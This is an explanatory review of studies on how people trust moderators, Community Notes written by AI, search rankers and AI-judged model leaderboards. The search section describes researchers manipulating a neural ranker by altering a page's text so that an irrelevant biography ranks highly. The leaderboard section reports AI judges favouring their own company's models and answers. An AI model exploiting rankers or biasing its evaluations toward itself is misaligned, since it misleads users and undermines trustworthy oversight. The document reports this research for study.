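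The choice of moderator may still matter a lot to people who care mainly about outcomes, because different moderators make different decisions. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* describes a 2026 study by Aviv Barnoy, who found that a platform's AI, its professional moderators and its registered users applied different thresholds when judging the same real comments. Pan and colleagues deliberately removed this effect by making the decisions random, so their figures measure only how much the moderator's identity matters when it doesn't affect the decision.

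### Impartial but not trusted

In Pan and colleagues' study, half of the participants called the algorithm the most impartial moderator, yet 34 percent called it the least trustworthy, almost as many as chose the contractor (35 percent). Those who trusted it least mostly thought it lacked human understanding or performed badly. Even its supporters often attached conditions. Some wanted proof that its designers had built it fairly, and a few wanted checks on its decisions or an appeal to a human.

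Contractors are the most identifiable of the four moderators, since each decision belongs to one paid employee. But participants who distrusted them complained about one person's bias and about employees carrying out the platform's agenda. A few thought that being paid made contractors accountable, while others thought it corrupted them. Forty-two percent of participants said that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. It is harder to say who is to blame for a group's bad decision, so most of these bystanders did not seem to want one person to blame.

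The experts' higher ratings may also depend on participants' politics. Some participants assumed that experts would be liberal, and the sample was too small to show whether conservatives rated them differently. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, a 2025 paper, points to high distrust of fact-checkers and journalists, particularly among Republicans.

### Naming the moderator

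Pan and colleagues always named a moderator, while Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible*, studied what happens when a platform doesn't. They built a simulated social network that 397 Americans used for two days, writing posts and logging in at least twice a day. Each day, participants came across a comment, either plainly harsh or ambiguous, with a notice that it was harassment and a link to the policy. The notice attributed the flag to "our automated system", to "other users" or to nobody.

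According to Unitary's *Human vs. Machine*, a summary by a company that sells AI moderation, participants trusted the automated system less than they trusted other users, but about as much as the unnamed source. They found the decisions about equally fair in all three cases and agreed with them to a similar extent. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that participants trusted all three sources about equally when a comment was clearly harassment, and doubted the AI's decisions and accountability only when the comment was ambiguous.

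Platforms therefore seem to gain little trust by hiding that an AI made the decision. People who see no name may assume that a machine was responsible. The dependence on ambiguity also fits Nagtegaal's results for complex tasks.

The experiment is weaker evidence about accountability than its title suggests. Ozanne and colleagues measured whether people thought the system acted in the best interest of all users, which is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence than to accountability. Someone could believe that a platform acts in users' interest and still have no way to make it correct a mistake. The human moderators were also a group of fellow users, so the results don't show how a named professional moderator would have compared.

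In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) tested letting users contribute to moderation rules. They showed 676 Americans a post that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts, along with the platform's policies. An AI, a human or both together had decided whether to flag it. Some participants saw no further information, others saw a list of keywords that indicated a violation, and a third group saw the list and could suggest words to add.

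Unitary reports that participants overall trusted human moderators no more than the AI. They were more trusting when a human and an AI decided together and when they could suggest keywords themselves. People who thought of machines as objective trusted the AI more, while those who thought machines could not understand emotion trusted it less.

The keyword list showed users part of the calculation, and adding to it gave them a small influence over it. Unlike Thibaut and Walker's process control, this influence was over a rule that would apply to everyone, which suggests that taking part can build trust even among people with nothing personally at stake. The researchers varied how much of the calculation users could see and influence, but did not compare different ways of calculating. In Penn State's account of the work, Sundar also defends automated moderation on ethical grounds, because it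 spares human moderators hours of viewing violent and hateful images.

People are much more negative when researchers ask about AI moderation in general. *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* reports a survey experiment in which Americans gave moderation that replaces human judgment the lowest support and trust of all the AI uses tested, including military drones. Molina and Sundar's participants could look at a particular post and the relevant policy, and many may have seen nothing wrong with the decision. People who imagine moderation in the abstract may think first of its mistakes.

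### When an appeal does not help

In the loan study, the chance to appeal made a refusal seem fairer, but *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) found no such benefit for moderation. In a large online experiment on unfavourable moderation decisions, the researchers tested several appeal designs, and none improved perceptions of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control compared with having no appeal.

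The appeals that people wrote help explain why. Users disputed the decision, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. In an ordinary appeal, someone applies the existing rules to one post again, so it can't settle a complaint about the rules or who should make them.

The paper's title suggests another explanation, that an appeal makes a decision seem fairer only if people believe it might change something. Readers of the loan story knew nothing about Kim's imaginary bank and could take its review at face value, whereas Facebook's users already had opinions about the company. The comparison also differed, because the bank without an appeal had openly refused Kim a review. These differences could explain the conflicting results without either study being wrong.

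Some users already know what happened and need someone with the power to reverse the decision. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended at a time when it required people to use their real names. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong, so the moderator's name or an explanation of the policy would have been little use to him.

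The party that demands an account of a decision may have to be human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, ran a vignette experiment on AI in the public sector that distinguished this party from the one giving the account. Participants thought humans had more legitimacy than AI systems to demand an account. In the loan study, though, people were about as satisfied when the same AI reconsidered Kim's application as when a human did. Perhaps people will let a machine reconsider a decision but not hold an organisation to account.

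### Who gets the blame

Even users who cannot change a decision may want someone to be angry with. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies that tested whether an algorithm can be the target of that anger. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated job applicants from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The story was based on a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped.

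Across the eight studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. A company also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when its employees did.

Participants in these studies knew who or what had made the decision. When it was an algorithm, knowing this gave them no one to blame, because they did not think an algorithm could be sexist, and this protected the company. Participants were more outraged when they read that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had written the algorithm, because they could now blame people who had a motive.

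People may therefore react calmly to an automated decision either because they think it was fair or because they can't see whom to blame for an unfair one. Bigman and colleagues warn that less outrage could weaken collective action against discrimination, in which case automation would remove some of the pressure to correct mistakes.

The evidence on motive is mixed, however. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people that found the opposite. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so disagreement between rival teams is unlikely to explain the difference.

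Other research, described in the 2024 review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, looked at mistakes that cost customers money. When a robot made the mistake instead of a human employee, people held the robot less responsible than they held the employee, but they held the company more responsible. This may be because customers can blame a company for giving a job to a robot that could not do it, even if nobody had a bad motive, whereas an accusation of discrimination usually involves somebody's prejudice.

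It is unclear which pattern applies to moderation. In Pan and colleagues' study, 16 percent of participants worried that the platform's biases could be programmed into the algorithm, while 25 percent thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda. So at least some users considered the company behind the algorithm, not just the algorithm itself.

### Notes that AI writes and people judge

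These moderation experiments from 2020 to 2022 predate the widespread use of chatbots, and they tested reactions to simulated or randomly chosen decisions. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, now provides evidence from a live platform. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

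The calculation, known as a bridging algorithm, models each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the model can attribute their ratings to a shared viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If raters on both sides like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, and the score rises. The same ratings could therefore approve a note under a simple majority vote but reject it under this calculation.

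In September 2025, X began to let AI programs write Community Notes, which it labels as AI-written. It was following a plan in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) to let both humans and AI write notes but only humans rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by researchers who work on the feature, reports that X's own AI writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 percent of those shown to everyone. Its notes received only 22 percent of ratings, partly because the program withdraws notes that are doing badly.

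X also makes the AI writers accountable to the raters by basing each program's daily quota on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by all the program's recent notes except undecided ones with very few ratings. If raters approved 18 of 100 such notes and rejected 8, the hit rate is 10 percent and the program can publish 50 notes a day. At 20 percent the limit rises to 500. Raters approve about 10.4 percent of human writers' notes on average and reject 9.0 percent, which would be a hit rate of 1.4 percent, so a program that wrote as well as the average volunteer would not qualify to write at scale.

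Miller and colleagues conclude that humans remain the ultimate authority. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, the raters have kept decision control, but AI has taken over much of the process control because it increasingly determines which notes they judge. Of the posts with a publicly displayed note, 42 percent had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues think this shows that volunteers saw no need to write another. It could also mean that volunteers write less when an AI has already written a note, although the number of notes X shows each day has grown by 86 percent since AI began writing them.

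Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested how raters responded to notes they knew an AI had written. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their program published 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters were more likely to say the AI's notes cited good sources and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. But they more often called the AI's notes unnecessary, typically because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

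Li and Bakker describe the AI notes' advantage as holding across the political spectrum. In their model with three groups of raters, however, it was about 0.10 points among left-leaning and neutral raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones, which is hard to distinguish from zero. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post usually gave them the same score. When the scores differed, the AI note scored higher 54 percent of the time. A smaller share of AI notes reached the public (13 percent, against 18 percent of human notes), but X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so AI notes often came later and collected fewer ratings.

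These ratings show that an AI label does not prevent people from finding a note helpful. They can't show how much the label matters, because the notes differed in sources, length and tone as well as authorship. If raters did mark notes down for being written by AI, better sources may have more than offset this. An experiment by Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues cite, also suggests that content matters, since readers trusted fact-checks more when a note explained what was wrong with the specific post than when it carried a generic warning.

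No single person is accountable for displaying a note on Community Notes, because the decision comes from many pseudonymous raters and a published formula. But any volunteer can help to change the result by adding a rating, and the AI writer loses part of its quota if raters reject its notes. If readers accept this arrangement, it is probably because they have a chance to get notes changed rather than because they have someone to blame. Neither study tested this, since both measured what raters thought of individual notes and not whether readers trusted the system that selected them.

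## Search results: trust in a ranking whose judge is a model

On Community Notes, people judge notes written by AI programs. Search engines reverse these roles, with a program ranking web pages that people write. Human voters judge some public rankings, such as leaderboards of AI models, but nobody checks the list that a search engine produces for one user's query. The user is still better placed than a refused loan applicant, because they can look at the results and see whether they make sense. If people rely on the judge mainly when they cannot assess a result themselves, the judge should matter relatively little in search.

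Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, examined how well people use this opportunity. In November and December 2025 they held three two-and-a-half-hour workshops in Glasgow with a total of 21 participants, recruited through campus posters and mailing lists. Participants tried out a search engine that ran on a copy of English-language Wikipedia and judged it against their own standards.

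### Matching words and matching meaning

The search engine had two rankers. BM25, which dates from the 1990s, matches words. It gives a page points for each query word it contains, with more points if the page uses the word often and if few other pages contain it. Each repetition adds less than the one before, and the formula adjusts for the length of the page.

Suppose a search engine covers a million pages, of which 50,000 contain "famous" and 10,000 contain "doctor". BM25 weights a word by the logarithm of the ratio of pages without it to pages with it, which gives about 2.9 for "famous" and 4.6 for "doctor". With a common setting, a page of average length gets the full weight for one mention and about twice the weight for ten. A page that uses "famous" ten times and never uses "doctor" therefore scores about 5.8, more than a page that uses "doctor" once. A biography of a celebrated surgeon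 that contains neither word scores zero.

MonoT5 is a neural model that estimates how well a page's meaning fits the query. In the workshops, it reordered the 100 pages that BM25 had ranked highest. It could move a surgeon's biography from 90th place to first, but it could not recover one that BM25 had left out of the top 100.

The researchers compared the rankers on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. A relevant page in position *r* scores 1/log₂(*r* + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. NDCG is the ranker's total divided by the total for the best possible order. For example, if only three pages are relevant and a ranker puts them fourth, eighth and tenth, it scores 0.43 + 0.32 + 0.29 = 1.04 points. The best order would score 2.13, so the NDCG is about 0.49.

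For the query "famous doctor", BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1. A ranker would score about 0.09 if it returned only one relevant page, in fourth or fifth place, when all ten results could have been relevant. The scores were much closer for "Tylenol" (0.80 for BM25 and 0.93 for MonoT5), an easier query because the brand name is the word to match.

NDCG, too, depends on someone judging which pages are relevant, in this case the paper's first author. It also does not reflect which of the relevant pages a ranker puts at the top. MonoT5's list of famous doctors had a perfect NDCG score, but participants noticed that it was mostly European men, and one wondered whether they were all dead.

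### How the better ranker gained authority

Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with BM25 and found the results too literal. They mostly saw this as a mechanical limitation, and one said they did not "expect tech to 'know' exactly what I meant". When they repeated the search with MonoT5, they found its results more credible. One participant said MonoT5 was "more like the common understanding of the world." They still criticised the list's lack of diversity but did not question whether the ranker was working properly.

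In the third task, participants could switch between the rankers, which the interface now called "Generic Keyword Search" and "AI-Powered Ranking". In the last task, they used MonoT5 to search for "Tylenol" and saw only the top five results. The researchers had moved an unrelated biography from 17th place into the top five by altering its text to exploit a weakness in the model.

At first, participants accepted the list as genuine, and one called the results "quite relevant". They became suspicious only after facilitators prompted them several times to look at individual results. One thought the AI might have made something up, while someone in another workshop suspected that the biography's subject had staged a publicity stunt. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, a participant said, "I thought AI would be wiser."

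Rezk and colleagues conclude that participants became less critical of MonoT5 as they came to trust it, even though they had come to audit it. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, participants had seen evidence of the ranker's ability and relied on it instead of checking. But a model that can interpret "famous doctor" may still be easy to trick. In Mok and colleagues' loan experiment, participants trusted the model less once they learned that it had made a mistake, but an error that nobody notices does not reduce trust in a ranker.

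The workshops cannot show how much of this authority came from MonoT5's performance. All participants saw the rankers in the same order and saw the "AI-Powered" label just before the test, so the label may have contributed. No group looked at the planted result in a BM25 ranking, or before seeing MonoT5 do well, so some people might have missed it anyway. Tylenol is an American brand of paracetamol that British shops do not normally sell, which could have made an odd result harder to spot. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same list to people who had first seen either good or bad results, with and without the AI label.

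### What the participants asked for

Before using the search engine, participants described what they wanted from a ranking, and during the tasks they said what they wanted to know or change. The table shows how often the researchers found each theme in the transcripts and notes.

| When | Theme | Times it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the search engine | Relevance | 22 |
| Before using the search engine | Freedom from bias | 15 |
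| Before using the search engine | Accuracy | 12 |
| Before using the search engine | Control over the results | 9 |
| While evaluating it | Control over the results | 20 |
| While evaluating it | Where the documents come from | 18 |
| While evaluating it | Ways to report problems or get them corrected | 9 |

They also wanted the ranking logic to be clearer, and one wrote a note asking what standards it used. This complicates the claim that people don't care how a result is calculated. They had accepted a manipulated list, yet they wanted to know which documents the engine searched, how it ordered them and how they could change the order. They may care about the calculation but see no need to examine it while the results look right.

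But the workshops encouraged these requests. Participants began by auditing TikTok under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain their recommendations. After each search task, they marked on a diagram of the search engine where they wanted more information or control. The counts are also of comments rather than people, so one talkative participant could have mentioned a theme several times.

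The third task gave participants some of the features they wanted, including page details, filters and a button that evened out the representation of different groups. These helped them see patterns of bias, but many thought the features came too late in the process. One compared them to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Earlier research that Rezk and colleagues cite also suggests that reordering results is unlikely to correct a bias fully if the first stage has already excluded relevant pages. In the workshops, that first stage was BM25, even when the interface described the ranking as AI-powered.

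### Showing the points behind a ranking

One way to make the logic clearer is to show why each result ranks where it does. Ramos and Eickhoff (2020) did this for BM25 in *Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to research the problems of high-speed flight in a collection of aerospace articles and then take a quiz. Fifty saw only the results' titles, 50 saw titles and abstracts, and 50 also saw coloured bars showing how many points each query word had added to a result's score.

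People who saw the bars rated the search engine 3.79 out of 5 on average across eight questions, compared with 3.09 among people who saw titles and abstracts and 3.25 among those who saw only titles. The table gives p-values for three of the questions, corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Statement | Bars compared with titles and abstracts | Bars compared with titles alone |
|---|---|---|
| The application clearly explains the rankings | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
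| The rankings correspond to how trustworthy the results were | below 0.001 | 0.19 |
| The results accurately represent the truth | 0.06 | 1.0 |

The evidence that the bars made the rankings clearer is strong, but the evidence that they raised trust is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The bars clearly improved only one of the two ratings closest to trust, and only compared with the version showing titles and abstracts, which was the least popular of the three. People with bars finished slightly faster than those with titles and abstracts (67.6 seconds against 70.7) but did no better on the quiz.

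The rise on the question about trustworthy results is also a little worrying. BM25 counts words and does not measure a document's reliability, so the bars gave people no reason to think higher results were more trustworthy. Explaining a calculation may lead people to credit it with qualities it does not measure.

This kind of explanation works because a BM25 score is a sum, and each bar shows one of the numbers added. MonoT5's score does not divide neatly into points for each word. So the results of the ranker that gained more authority in the workshops would have been harder to explain.

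### Following the order

People relied on the order of search results long before neural rankers. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eye movements of American college students as they searched. Some students saw Google's results in their original order, some saw the first two swapped, and others saw all ten reversed. Students strongly favoured links near the top, even when those links' summaries were less relevant.

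Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016. Those who saw the reversed list looked at it for an average of 37.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal list. Position had more influence than relevance on where they looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. The study had only about eight students per group, too few to show that trust in Google had fallen. Many tasks, such as finding a zoo's homepage, also had an obvious right answer, so students could easily recognise a relevant result further down the list.

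Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, studied a feed with no right answer. In August 2025 they showed 585 Americans screenshots of Reddit's popular posts page and asked them to choose one to three of the ten posts that they wanted to read. They rotated the order so that different participants saw the same post in different positions. By a rough calculation from their figures, participants chose the post in first place about 36 percent of the time and a post in the bottom half about 23 percent of the time. In the researchers' statistical model, moving a post from the top to the bottom half lowered its odds of selection by about 40 percent.

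Participants mostly explained their choices by the content (94 percent) and rarely by position (4.6 percent). Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. A ranking can therefore direct people's attention without changing their opinion of the items, perhaps because they start reading at the top. Hiding the numbers of upvotes and comments made no clear difference, although every post was popular enough to appear on the page.

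Following the order of search results can be sensible. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a user who knows that the order is informative but imperfect. Looking at each result takes some effort, so the user stops when the best one so far is good enough compared with what the rest of the page is likely to offer. With a better ranker, users gain less from looking further, so more of them stop at the first result. Some would have stopped there whatever its quality. The search engine then collects less evidence about lower results, which makes its mistakes harder to discover.

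Ma's model fits MonoT5's growing authority, but it doesn't explain why participants in Glasgow missed the planted result. The model assumes that looking at a result reveals how relevant it is and that the ranker's errors are random. Neither assumption held in Glasgow, where participants missed a deliberately planted result that was in front of them. A ranker's past performance helps predict how often it will make ordinary mistakes, but is a poor guide to how it will handle a page designed to deceive it.

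### One answer above the links

Search engines increasingly put an AI-written answer above the list of links, so users may not look at the ranking at all. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. The share of American queries with an AI answer rose from 42 to 67 percent, and the number of countries with such answers rose from 7 to 229. They also cite a 2025 Pew analysis in which users clicked on a traditional result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one. AI summaries may appear more often for questions that need no further reading, so they may not have caused the whole difference.

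In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether people trust search answers less because an AI wrote them. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the text presented as plain AI answers. Another saw the same text formatted as a traditional search result and read that AI had not created it. The other four groups saw AI answers with an extra feature. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale, and the table compares each group with the plain AI group.

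| What differed | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as traditional search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links to references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours showing how certain each statement was | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Percentage of users who found the answer helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| General explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The gap in trust between AI and traditional search was tiny and may not be real. The main analysis counted each person's nine ratings as separate evidence, which can make a gap look more certain than it is. When Li and Aral randomly reassigned people to groups 500 times, gaps at least that large appeared in 27 percent of cases. The gap in willingness to share passed the same test. People may be willing to believe an AI answer but reluctant to share it with a friend.

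The AI label significantly lowered trust on only one topic, government policy against inflation, where the answer wrongly included measures for fighting falling prices. People may have been less forgiving of the error when they thought an AI had made it, as in Mok and colleagues' loan experiment. But the answer about vaccines also contained an error, and the drop in trust was not significant there.

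References raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were valid. In the invalid versions, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Participants seem to have treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, without checking where they led. Similarly, in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, a human official who seldom reviewed the algorithm's decisions still reassured people.

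The colours lowered trust, especially when they marked only doubtful statements. Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI's certainty makes people trust it less whether that certainty is high or low. But every version with colours marked some statements as doubtful, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if people saw only signs of high certainty.

Other users' opinions affected trust more than the AI label did. People trusted an answer 0.21 points less when the page reported that 5 to 35 percent of users had found such information helpful than when it reported 65 to 95 percent. The average effect in the table is close to zero because it combines these two versions.

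Only the general explanation described the calculation. It did not raise trust on average, but it did among people who had never used generative AI. It covered the strengths and weaknesses of AI search in general, whereas Ramos and Eickhoff's bars showed why a particular result ranked where it did. That may be why the bars had more effect, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and questions.

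People can be influenced by an AI answer even if they do not trust it especially highly. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes in the direction they stressed, by 0.25 standard deviations for benefits and 0.27 for harms. Putting the summary at the top instead of the middle added a further 0.10 for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but only the increase for harms was significant on its own.

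As with the links in earlier experiments, the summary's position affected attitudes, but it explained only 0.4 percent of the variation, while the presence of a summary explained 5.2 percent. No version had a summary written by a human, so the experiment cannot show whether people were responding to the AI or just to a short, clear text. However, summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who already trusted AI in general, so it probably mattered to some participants that an AI wrote the summary.

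## Leaderboards of AI models: human voters, fixed tests and AI judges

A ranking of AI models is harder to check than a page of search results, because trying a dozen models on real work could take weeks. Many people choosing a model consult a public leaderboard instead. There are two main kinds of leaderboard.

A fixed test gives every model the same questions and compares the answers with a key. An arena asks people to vote on answers to their own questions. On the best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena), a user types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the user picks the better reply or calls a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after each vote and excludes votes from its rankings if the voter could already see them. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

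On a fixed test, a model's answers are checked against an answer key, and the score is often just the percentage correct. In an arena, people vote on pairs of models, and calculating the ranking is more complicated because nobody votes on every pair. Some leaderboards keep the arena format but replace the voters with an AI model, called an AI judge.

### From votes to ratings

Arenas usually report ratings on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use for players. If models A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, the probability that a voter prefers A is

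P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a model with a 400-point lead has a 10/11 chance, or about 91 percent. Inverting the formula converts votes into a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses).

If human voters prefer A in 64 of 100 comparisons, A's ratio of wins to losses is 64/36, or 1.78, and A leads B by about 100 points. If an AI judge reads the same 100 pairs of answers and prefers A in only 45, the ratio is 45/55, or 0.82, and the same formula puts B ahead by about 35 points.

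With more than two models, arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings that make all the votes together most probable. At those ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Traditional Elo ratings instead change after every game. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that if models have true strengths, ratings fitted to all the votes at once settle on them, while traditional Elo ratings never do.

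A judge's preferences may not fit a single ranking. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the rating formula predicts that A will beat C about 76 percent of the time, but a judge could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for such circles when three AI models compared homeless households in need of housing and emergency patients in need of treatment. The more circles a judge produces, the more the ranking depends on how the formula resolves them. The model with the fewest circles was not the one whose rankings changed least from run to run.

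### Eight computer scientists

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, recruiting them through the University of Waterloo in Canada and through personal contacts. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two had recently finished doctorates.

| What the interviewees preferred, did or wanted | Number (of 8) |
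|---|---|
| Preferred human-voted arenas to fixed tests | 8 |
| Relied mainly on peers' advice to choose a model | 7 |
| Wanted leaderboards to show cost | 7 |
| Wanted separate scores for different tasks | 5 |
| Wanted to know who the voters are | 4 |

All the participants preferred arenas, but their reasons concerned the questions and the scores as well as the judges, so the preference doesn't clearly show that people care most about who judges. One found arenas more reliable because the prompts came from real users. People outside language research found test scores hard to interpret, and one did not know what it meant for a model to get 68 or 72 percent on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. Seven pointed out that companies can train models to do well on a fixed test, while five worried about people manipulating arena votes.

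Besides separate task scores, participants asked for confidence intervals, which show how far a rating might be from the true value, so that they could tell real differences from noise. One researcher in systems and privacy trusted the mathematics of the ranking algorithms but not the benchmark data fed into them. This is reasonable, since even a correct formula produces a bad ranking from bad evaluations.

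The peers whose advice they took were people whose judgment they knew, much like the teachers in the school study. They trusted vendors less than peers and independent testers, because vendors have a motive to promote their own models.

Eight experts are far too few to represent computer scientists, let alone the public. Even if they had been a random sample, a unanimous answer would be compatible with about a third of such researchers preferring fixed tests. Five of them knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the researchers showed them a short visual guide to the two kinds during it. That makes it hard to accept the paper's headline claim that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway, since only three described using one to narrow their options. The interviews also didn't compare human voters with AI judges, or one rating formula with another.

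### When the judge changes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested what happens when AI judges replace the voters. They gave five AI judges 4,000 pairs of answers, written by nine models, that Arena users had voted on in 2025. The judges did not see the models' names, which matters because labels that name a text's source can also sway AI judges. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and if its choice changed, the pair counted as a tie. The same rating formula then turned each set of choices into a ranking.

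Nine models form 36 pairs. By chance alone, a ranking would put about 18 of them in the opposite order from the voters' ranking.

| AI judge | Company | Pairs in the opposite order from the voters' ranking (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 15 |

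Some AI judges came close to the voters' ranking, but Luna did little better than chance, possibly because it ran with its reasoning turned off. Two of the three low-cost judges, Flash-Lite and Haiku, agreed with the voters most, while the larger Claude models agreed less. The larger models are not necessarily worse judges, because a vote records what one user liked and larger models may give more weight to correctness.

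The voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. Flash-Lite and Haiku reproduced the voters' choice in 22 of these with as few as 25 comparisons per pair, but Luna failed to do so reliably in 16 of them, even with the largest samples available. Extra comparisons reduce chance errors, but they cannot correct a judge's systematic differences from the voters.

Some of those preferences favoured the judge's own company. Voters ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, whereas Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. But Haiku rated its own company's models lower than the voters did, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models. In a separate study, Arena found that AI judges chose their own answers 70 percent more often than humans chose those answers.

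AI judges also disagree. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that replacing one company's judge with another's reversed the ranking within 8 to 13 of 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. In one comparison, Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above the Chinese model Qwen3, while three Claude judges put Qwen3 ahead.

Agreement among AI judges does not prove they are right either. Han and Kim describe an analysis by Arena in which twelve AI judges evaluated the same pairs of answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have had unusual taste, and a single vote per pair is not enough to tell which.

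### Charts and correctness

People and AI judges still disagree when the work is longer and more technical. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an arena where users upload data and compare two complete analyses, with reports and charts. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on twelve models. Three AI judges then judged 500 of those pairs, and each agreed with the human voter about two-thirds of the time.

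The researchers fitted the same formula to each set of choices and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The AI judges' rankings had correlations of 0.455, 0.538 and 0.643 with the human ranking. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because 500 comparisons across 66 pairs of models average fewer than eight per pair.

The disagreements followed a pattern. When one report had more figures than the other, people chose it 69.7 percent of the time and the AI judges 56.7 percent. The AI judges more often chose analyses that had made more use of software tools, and their explanations emphasized validation and statistical support. In 37 cases the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People picked the more correct report in only 40.5 percent of these cases, while the AI judges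 did so in 68 to 78 percent. But the AI judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so this gap doesn't show that they judged better than people.

A ranking reflects what its judges look for, so a user who wants a clear report for a meeting might reasonably follow the human ranking, while one who needs reliable statistics might prefer the AI judges' ranking. Knowing who votes, as the interviewees asked to, would therefore help users choose between them.

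### When the judge matters less

Changing the judge should matter less when answers are plainly right or wrong. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with accuracy rankings wherever a correct answer was available. *Before the Action* (2026) compared an AI judge's ranking of sixteen models with that of human experts. The two rankings nearly matched in financial analysis (Kendall correlation 0.97) but agreed much less in biomedical science (0.53), although they still had the same top three models there.

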